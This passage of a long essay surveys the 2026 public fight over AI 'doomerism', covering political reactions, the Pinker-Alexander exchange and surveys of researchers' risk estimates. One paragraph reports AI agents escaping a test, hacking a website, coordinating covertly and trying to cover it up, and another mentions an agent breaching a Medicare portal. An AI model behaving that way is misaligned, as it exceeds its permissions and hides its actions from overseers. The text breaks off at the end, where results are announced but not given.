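Five days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. He wanted to begin a "battle plan" against them, but he also told readers to "avoid doomerism". By this he meant partly the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and partly a broader way of thinking about the risks. He wrote that he believed deeply in people's ability to prevail. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

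A belief that doom is inevitable can be self-fulfilling, because people who hold it have no reason to work on safety. But few of the people called doomers hold it, and even Yudkowsky told his readers to keep working. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei was posing as the reasonable man between two extremes and "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". Mowshowitz has a point, since lying between two other views doesn't make a view more likely to be true. Amodei may still have needed the distinction to keep readers who would have stopped reading at the first mention of doom, though it did not protect him for long.

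In an April interview with The San Francisco Standard, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, placed his company between two extremes. According to Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, Lehane described one group that expected everyone to live in beachside homes and paint watercolors, and another he called "the doomers, who have a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He was mocking both groups, which is lost when people quote only the second description.

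Lehane was speaking days after a 20-year-old man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Authorities found a manifesto that warned of human extinction and threatened murder. Lehane said that some of the public conversation was irresponsible and that such ideas "do have consequences". His worry is reasonable, and people who say that a company may kill everyone should also say plainly that they reject violence. But fear of extinction was evidently not the only source of the anger. Someone had also fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana councilman who supported a data center, and the note left at the door was about data centers.

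Many of the alarming forecasts also came from the industry. Amodei had predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, expected machines to do most white-collar tasks within 18 months. In Gizmodo's summary, Lehane's view was that nobody had properly sold doomers on the benefits. But a better sales pitch does not address the fears of someone who already believes AI could cure cancer but also believes it could kill people.

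"A dark view of humanity" misdescribes most of these people. They worry about what machines will do, or about companies that would fall behind if they slowed down while their rivals carried on. Those who ask for a treaty assume that governments can cooperate, which is a fairly hopeful view of humanity. Altman himself had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

### What Mythos changed

In April Anthropic also announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Citing people familiar with the discussions, Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) describes days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120.

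President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office. By May 2026, his officials were discussing an order that might have brought back government review of powerful models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the government early access to their models. The office that would examine them had been called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the administration removed "safety" from its name. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, contrasts the administration's new interest in review with Vance's earlier speech in Paris, which dismissed "hand-wringing" about safety.

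The administration was also pursuing conflicting policies. It had tried to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use", so some officials were removing Anthropic's models from government while others were trying to give more agencies access to Mythos. In April, officials were still pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their own AI safety bills.

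"Doomer moment" overstates what happened. Officials were reacting to a skill they could watch a model use, and someone can want the government to test for hacking while thinking that talk of extinction is absurd. The size of the threat was also disputed. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Still, these officials seem to have responded to new evidence after three years of warnings had failed to persuade them.

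In July, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in advanced AI, told Axios that it was "complete nonsense" to think AI would end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* reports that he considered it more dangerous to scare workers and companies away from AI. He urged policymakers to listen to more than "one or two" chief executives and to avoid rules based on "science fiction". He also suggested that some companies wanted regulations that would favor them.

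Huang didn't name anyone. If he meant Amodei, he was attacking a larger claim than Amodei had made, since entry-level office jobs are only a small part of all jobs. Huang's company gains from rapid AI adoption, but it also sells to Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it some reason not to quarrel with them. His point about consulting more people is sound regardless.

Late that month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that outside investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had used secret message boards to coordinate the attack and then tried to cover it up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, felt the incident was "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover.

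Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, drew the opposite lesson from another breach, in which an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal. He argued that the real danger is mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on a "machine god" makes it worse. Tighter permissions and better monitoring would help on either view. Cotra and Korman disagree about whether such measures will still work on more capable agents. The Hugging Face agents showed no superhuman intelligence, so their behavior cannot settle that question.

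### September

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do, and he said that insiders sounded calmer in public than in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which described him as a low-level employee of four months, counted 142 million views within about a day and a half.

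His colleagues' reaction gave the warning more weight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying at the company, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. In the same post he called the risk from present models low, but he was worried about a superintelligence that might arise once AI systems could improve themselves. Anthropic did not yet have a plan for that.

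Neither man was resigned to defeat. Coxon wanted governments to act, and Hubinger was still working on the problem. Their posts show that they were worried and willing to say so, but give outsiders little way to check the 10% figure.

Politicians responded within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, who had fought for the ban on state AI laws the year before, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. By September 11 a senior defense official had rejected the warning, as Claims Journal reported in *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026).

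That weekend, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He began with the benefits of AI. His father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He admitted that his company's warnings led people to accuse it of hype, regulatory capture and "doomerism", a fault he had told others in January to avoid.

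The heads of two competing companies, Altman and Elon Musk, welcomed the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but asked why the companies in it should set the pace. He pointed out that Anthropic was ahead, was preparing to sell shares and boasted of a $30 trillion market. When competitors agree to slow down together, customers have reason to be suspicious even if the competitors are sincere. That is a good argument for putting somebody else in charge of the pace, but it doesn't weaken Amodei's case for a slower one.

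In its first replies, the administration paid less attention to who should decide. SUGATA AI's *AI and the end of humanity?* reproduces a CNN headline, "AI and the end of humanity? OK, 'doomer' says one Trump official". Calling someone a "doomer" doesn't require estimating a risk or reading a proposal. On September 14 Trump dismissed fears that AI would take over the world as a "hoax". In *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, Hallas (2026) saw Trump heading for a fight with both Congress and the industry's leaders.

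"Hoax" is a stronger charge than "mistake", because a hoax requires someone who knows the story is false. Hubinger might be wrong about the 10%, but if he believes it, he is not perpetrating a hoax. To support the charge, Trump would have needed evidence that the people giving the warnings did not believe them.

### Two theories of a campaign

Some of Trump's supporters thought they had found such evidence. The Daily Wire called Coxon's resignation "an op", relying partly on the researcher Parker Thayer, who had checked who shared the announcement in its first 15 minutes. They included officers of three AI policy groups: Encode AI, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project. Thayer traced money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, to all three or their affiliates. The grants included more than $2.5 million for the AI Futures Project since 2024 and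 $516,000 for Encode in 2025. Thayer asked what the odds were that the first three would share a donor.

The odds are not very long, because Tallinn funds so much of this small field. If his money reached 60% of the groups that campaign about AI risk (an invented figure), the chance that three groups picked at random had all received some of it would be about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated with any third party. The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive story ready, so he had plainly planned the publicity, and he may have told sympathizers in advance, as people who resign in protest often do.

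It is much harder to show that Anthropic arranged the resignation to bring in rules that would cripple its rivals. Coxon accused Anthropic by name, shortly before the company hoped to sell shares, and the ban he suggested would have applied to Anthropic too. The Daily Wire admitted that this looked like self-sabotage, and compared it to Taco Bell advertising a burrito by describing the damage to customers' intestines. It thought Anthropic wanted regulation because it was falling behind OpenAI, whereas Karpf stressed that Anthropic was winning. If critics can find a selfish motive whether Anthropic is ahead or behind, finding one does little to help them judge whether the warning is true.

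In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) gave three reasons to reject such theories: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be remarkably stupid. The second reason is hard to dispute, since Amodei, for instance, was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. This counts against the idea that executives invented the danger, but not against the idea that they profit from it.

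Tyler Johnston (2026) argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic, that people tied to the industry and the White House had produced and amplified much of the reaction against Coxon. Johnston was also a party to the dispute, as the founder of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies to account. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and criticizing METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. All nine increased sharply after September 8.

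Johnston found that the most active accounts included Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, a podcast linked to it, and political groups such as Leading the Future. The White House had also shared a post from a Pentagon account that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". These public accounts have known interests, and his evidence that they took a large part in the backlash is fairly good.

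The evidence that they coordinated it is weaker. Johnston searched for posts that made these attacks and then looked at who wrote them, so his method cannot show how much of the wider public's doubt came from the same people. One would also expect a sudden increase if thousands of people had reacted independently to the biggest AI story of the year. He found heavy posting from commentators with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who thought the safety fears were industry hype. He acknowledged that well-funded groups were promoting the warnings, and thought they deserved skepticism too.

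Thayer and Johnston both began with people who had shared a message, found that some of them had financial backing, and suggested that the money explained the message. Organized groups on both sides were certainly trying to influence the public. But Hubinger, Cruz and Trump had all spoken for themselves by then, and a list of donors cannot show which of them was right.

### Divisions on the left and the right

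The early calls for regulation came mostly from Democrats, although Axios described the alarm in Congress as bipartisan. By one count that The Daily Wire quoted, two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives answered Coxon's post with such calls, and 19 of those 22 were Democrats. The three Republicans were Cruz and two members of the House, Anna Paulina Luna and Nathaniel Moran.

However, each party's supporters disagreed among themselves. The Daily Wire's conservative writer thought Coxon's resignation was a stunt and feared that Democrats would use regulation to control what people can read. He also said that he had always leaned toward the AI skeptics, that misalignment was not an "outlandish" fantasy, and that it was unwise to let trillion-dollar companies do as they liked. He called both camps "cartoon caricatures". His position is closer to DeSantis's than to Sacks's.

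The left was arguing about AI well before September. In February, Kagan-Kans (2026) observed in *The left is missing out on AI* that Sanders was unusual among American leftists in taking advanced AI seriously. Many others shared the view of the writer Cory Doctorow, who called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". The Nation had compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's. This view is hard to defend now that AI systems solve famous open problems in mathematics.

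On September 14 The Nation published Futrelle's article, which urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. The same day, in The Intercept's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that a choice between apocalypse and redemption makes people overlook data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Both articles can be right, because an AI system can choose targets in a war today and also be dangerous in the future. Lennard's objection does not depend on AI being weak.

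Aronoff (2026) made a related complaint in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, published in The New Republic. She argued that chief executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of laws for their companies. That applies to hostile attention as well as flattering attention. On September 24, Curi and Caputo (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that allies of Trump were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". People can argue for months about whether Amodei is a doomer without asking whether outsiders should inspect his company's models.

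### From "hoax" to outside auditors

Trump's policy soon diverged from what the word "hoax" suggested. His administration was already divided over whether to rein in AI when he used the word, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). Fifteen days later, on September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. An executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use the doomers' term "Super Intelligence" for any kind of AI, which is not what the doomers meant by it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

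In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Two weeks later, the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

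Trump first called the fears behind outside audits a "hoax", then talked of guardrails, and then moved back toward hostility to regulation. Meanwhile, the government's checks on the largest companies mostly increased from May onward. The companies that agreed to audits didn't fit the labels of optimist and pessimist any better. Nvidia agreed to the same audits as Anthropic, although Huang had called the fear of extinction nonsense. The companies promised Trump these outside audits even though California had left them out of its own law.

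Trump consistently accepted checks that companies volunteered for and opposed checks that a law would impose. Voluntary promises are quick to make and easy to revise, but a company can also abandon them when they become expensive, which is when they matter most. Amodei wanted legislation as well, and in November he set out principles for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and he rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On that view, warning people can help reduce the risk, so it isn't defeatist.

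The same vocabulary remained in use after the policy changed. On December 3, RealClearPolitics' *The Case for Optimism and the Trouble With AI Doomers* (2026) pointed readers to a Vox essay, and the same page carried a video of Sanders declaring AI a national emergency.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, spent that autumn arguing publicly about AI. Their exchange is unusually useful because both are careful writers who admire much of each other's work, and because they kept switching between discussing AI and discussing each other.

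The exchange began on September 20, when Alexander told Pinker on X that he had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. In another post he accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that "we're only scared of AI because we're male" and that people with unconventional lifestyles cannot be trusted. The words "us" and "we" show that Alexander was defending a group he belonged to as well as a forecast.

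Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined to debate. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs. In the only one he had done, an opponent opened by calling his hair effeminate. The letter is persuasive on how to argue, and the Munk Debate on AI had the faults it describes.

Pinker then praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, said he had never called him names, and stood by his judgment that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous". He added that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, which is correct but does not quite answer Alexander's complaint. Alexander had objected to what Pinker said or passed on about AI doomers as a group, not to insults against himself. If Pinker did share posts that explained the fear of AI by sex or lifestyle, those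 posts were about the people who hold it rather than their ideas.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) openly combined arguments about AI with an attack on Pinker's honor. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had proposed one only because California law forbade him to challenge Pinker to a duel. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to watch him squirm. But he promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and impugn his honor afterward, so readers could judge the two separately.

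Pinker's first argument was that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever one calls the difference. Psychologists find that mental abilities tend to correlate in people, and have found something similar in rats and primates. AI models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. Alexander argued that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human ability.

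Alexander also pointed to Pinker's record as a forecaster. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome simple reasoning failures, such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and in 2023 he had doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Later models did such sums easily. A forecaster's record is fair evidence of how far to trust the next forecast, so this passage is still about AI. Alexander turns to Pinker's character when he concludes that Pinker is "just being stubborn".

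Alexander has the stronger argument on whether AI will keep improving, but he has not shown that it will kill anyone. That also depends on what a more intelligent system would try to do and whether people could stop it. Pinker's remark about experiments also holds. A superintelligence designing a drug or a virus might still have to wait for cells to grow, though this would slow it more than stop it.

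In November, Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He opened with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Alexander and the AI Futures Project, in which an AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons. Pinker remarked that 2027, which the authors had considered the most likely year, was about six weeks away. This is good mockery but a slightly unfair argument, because the killing happens in mid-2030 in the passage he quotes. The authors had given 2027 as the most likely year for extremely capable AI to arrive, and they thought it could easily take longer.

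Alexander had put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker called such odds "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). He was repeating the fair objection that such numbers are not measurements, but he also treated an estimate as a sign of temperament. Yet he had taken the same odds seriously enough to compare them with Marco Rubio's odds of winning the Republican nomination in 2028.

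Robbins, who wrote her commentary in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, noticed how little the two men disagreed about policy. Both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it. Their quarrel had still grown to dozens of pages and talk of duels.

Pinker and Alexander's quarrel doesn't come from different views of progress in general either. Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) is one of the best-known defenses of the view that reason and science have made life better, and he wrote that he and Alexander "agree on almost everything". They disagree about whether AI resembles the problems people have solved before, which the record of progress cannot settle. Alexander gave his figure of one in three in an essay on why he was less of a doomer than some people. He is an optimist in the ordinary sense, since he thinks humanity will probably survive.

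## What AI researchers believe when they are asked

Many AI researchers share a milder version of Scott Alexander's mixture of hope and fear. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published two years later.

### Optimists who fear extinction

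The team, mostly from the research group AI Impacts, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 15% replied. Participants had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Here is how two invented researchers might have answered.

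| Long-run effect on humanity | Erik | Farah |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) | 25% | 10% |
| On balance good | 35% | 20% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 35% |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 7% | 15% |

Erik is a "net optimist" because he gives 60% to the two good outcomes and 20% to the two bad ones. Farah is a "net pessimist", with 30% on good outcomes and 50% on bad ones. In the real survey, 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these net optimists, like Erik, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the net pessimists, 59%, like Farah, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

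About a third of participants (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 33%) were optimists with a p(doom) of 5% or more, at least if "extremely bad" means doom. A reporter who asked Erik whether AI would turn out well would call him an optimist, and one who asked for his p(doom) might call him a doomer. Across the whole sample, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the average was 9%. Nearly two-thirds of participants gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

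Their views on speed don't fit the two camps either. Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future. 5% chose "much slower" and 16% "much faster", while the rest chose the current speed or close to it. About 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, but only 35% preferred slower progress. That suggests at least a third wanted more safety work without a slowdown, a position without a name in the public debate.

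### Did the questions produce the answers?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected that some required participants to assume that machines will outperform people at every task, which not all researchers expect. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

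Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should be done to find out. Her reply defends asking about extinction, but not the way she asked. The survey's design is a better answer, because each participant was also asked one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, without being told to assume that such machines would exist. The median answers to these questions were still 5% or 10%.

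Researchers who fear AI may also have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace points out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. She also found that people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave a median estimate of extinction or something similar that was also 5%, so the result does not depend on a minority of deeply worried researchers. The estimate could still be skewed for other reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, where many skeptics of the extinction debate publish.

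Grace concedes that nobody knows exactly which disasters participants had in mind. Some wrote in outcomes other than extinction, so the answers don't fully support a headline about a "5% chance of extinction".

Dietterich also doubted that most participants had analyzed the risks carefully, and the survey's results support him. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, it gave a 50% chance only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Participants also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI systems have already solved famous open problems, far sooner than participants expected.

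The wording can matter even more when the probabilities are small. In an earlier study by other researchers, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower if they had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that an AI researcher who meant one in a million would presumably have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. This reply is reasonable, but the survey is still much better evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously than of how large the risk is.

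### Tools and agents

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), at first appears to find two camps. Field questioned 111 people, about 10% of those he had emailed. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters.

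Researchers in the "controllable tool" cluster believe that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster believe that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

These are clusters of beliefs, though, not of people. Someone who accepts one statement in a cluster is more likely to accept the others, but the correlations are loose enough to allow many mixed views. For example, 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field gives 78% in his summary), and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so about a fifth of participants or more must have agreed with both statements.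 The two are compatible, since a person can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and that engineers should still guard against it.

Field also tested whether participants knew AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. He writes in his summary that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well and 63% had at most heard the name. The least familiar participants also tended to be the least concerned, and Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments.

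He may be right, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing this term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Causation could also run the other way, since people who are worried have more reason to read about safety. And 51% of participants agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, so many must have accepted the idea without knowing the term.

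Field's experiment counts slightly against his explanation. He gave each participant one of four short readings, including part of Bill Joy's warning from 2000 and a news article that did not mention extinction. None of them clearly changed people's opinions. If skeptics simply hadn't met the arguments, a good summary might have moved them a little. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached that stage.

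### A 5% chance and a 3% worry

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024. They analyzed 4,260 responses, all from the summer of 2024. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Deliberate misuse was the most common concern, at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use, misinformation and lost jobs. Hype (5.1%) also ranked above existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to AI safety's focus on "long-term, speculative risks". They criticize the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if their expertise let them predict the future.

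Both surveys can be right, because AI Impacts asked how likely a disaster is, while UCL asked which worry comes first. Erik can give a 7% chance to an extremely bad outcome someday and still worry most about faked videos, because he sees them every week and expects them to disrupt the next election. If all 3,718 people had thought like Erik, the median answer to the AI Impacts question would have been 7%, and none of them would have named extinction in the UCL survey.

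The two surveys' results agree fairly well where their questions are similar. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern 11 possible harms deserved. False information came first there, with 86% calling it a "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They put fears about alignment and control (4.0%) and fears that people would lose power over their lives (1.0%) in separate categories. Together the three categories come to at most 8.4%, since one answer could belong to several. Some of those who wrote about malicious use may have been thinking of an engineered plague. Karanam did most of this sorting by hand, as she explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* She answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not", although she grants that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Her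 answer goes too far, because people can be concerned about something that isn't their greatest worry.

The analysis included only about 4% of the people the UCL team contacted. The team offered no payment, and more than three-quarters of the participants worked at universities or research organizations, so industry had little representation. Even so, the survey is good evidence against the idea that most AI researchers think of extinction when they worry about AI. It also doesn't suggest that the profession is pessimistic. 87% of participants said that AI's benefits were greater than its risks or that the two balanced, and 9% said that the risks were greater.

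O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and others, which grouped people by their views of both risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, was "ambivalent", seeing high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were skeptical. Among the public, 21.2% were ambivalent. If "optimist" and "pessimist" described researchers well, one would expect the largest group to be either positive or skeptical.

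People outside the profession can have equally mixed views. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with users of its Claude models, reports that hope and alarm "coexist as tensions within each person". The interviewees had chosen to use the product and talk to an AI interviewer about it, so they can't represent everyone.

### How bad is "catastrophic"?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The project, from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts came from industry, academia, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland (2026), so not all of them were AI researchers.

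For each risk in their own field, the experts estimated how likely each of five levels of harm was in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, the experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

"Catastrophic" covers much smaller disasters here than an extremely bad long-run outcome, so this estimate is less alarming than it sounds beside the 5% figure. A million deaths would qualify, and so would a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments have produced figures of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, partly because one set the threshold at 800 million deaths. An expert could give a 20% chance to a "catastrophe" in this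 study and still have a p(doom) near zero.

It would also be a mistake to combine the probabilities of the 18 risks. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the same event, such as a cyberattack by an AI system with dangerous capabilities, might count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues therefore warn readers not to infer that the experts thought a catastrophe likely.

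The study's method was a careful form of hedging, although Axios told its readers that "The experts aren't hedging." The experts assigned a good deal of probability to middling harms as well as to catastrophic ones, and they disagreed about priorities. When each chose three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

The study's most useful feature is its two sets of estimates. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from about 21.5% to 12%. Ann and Ben needed this kind of figure to decide about a pause. Unfortunately, Saeri and colleagues did not specify the efforts, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law. The experts did think action would help with all 24 risks, which is hard to reconcile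 with the picture of worried people as defeatists.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) shows that expecting powerful AI soon can be far from both optimism and doomerism, though it is sometimes treated as a sign of one or the other. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. Of the employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the employees, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

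In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups disagreed much more about how capable AI would become than about what capable AI would do to the job market. Different experiences with AI may partly explain this. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of the employees said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three quarters, compared with 26% of the public.

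An Anthropic employee might be very hopeful about medicine and very worried about jobs because of the same forecast. Sacher and colleagues work for or with a company that profits from high expectations. Its employees chose to work there, many presumably because they expected AI to matter. These employees are not a sample of AI researchers in general, and many are not researchers. We can also learn little from these questions about how dangerous they think AI is.

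### What the disagreement is about

Researchers still disagree widely about the risk. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun has put it below 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tried to find out why such gaps persist.

In 2023 it brought together 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to identify where they disagree. The concerned group were experts on AI and related risks. The skeptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Over about two months they read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

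Neither group moved much toward the other. At the end, the concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The best short-term test of their disagreement they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI had certain dangerous abilities, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time.

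The institute had picked people because they disagreed, and few of the skeptics were AI researchers, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the profession. But the thousand-year answers show that the skeptics also thought AI could do harm and something terrible could happen to humanity, and that much of the dispute was about how soon it might happen.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion from public conversations. They took arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and early 2026 and used language models to split each one into a conclusion and its premises, which could be causal claims, forecasts, current facts, values or definitions. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else.

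For existential risk, the results were as follows. The small remainder concerns definitions.

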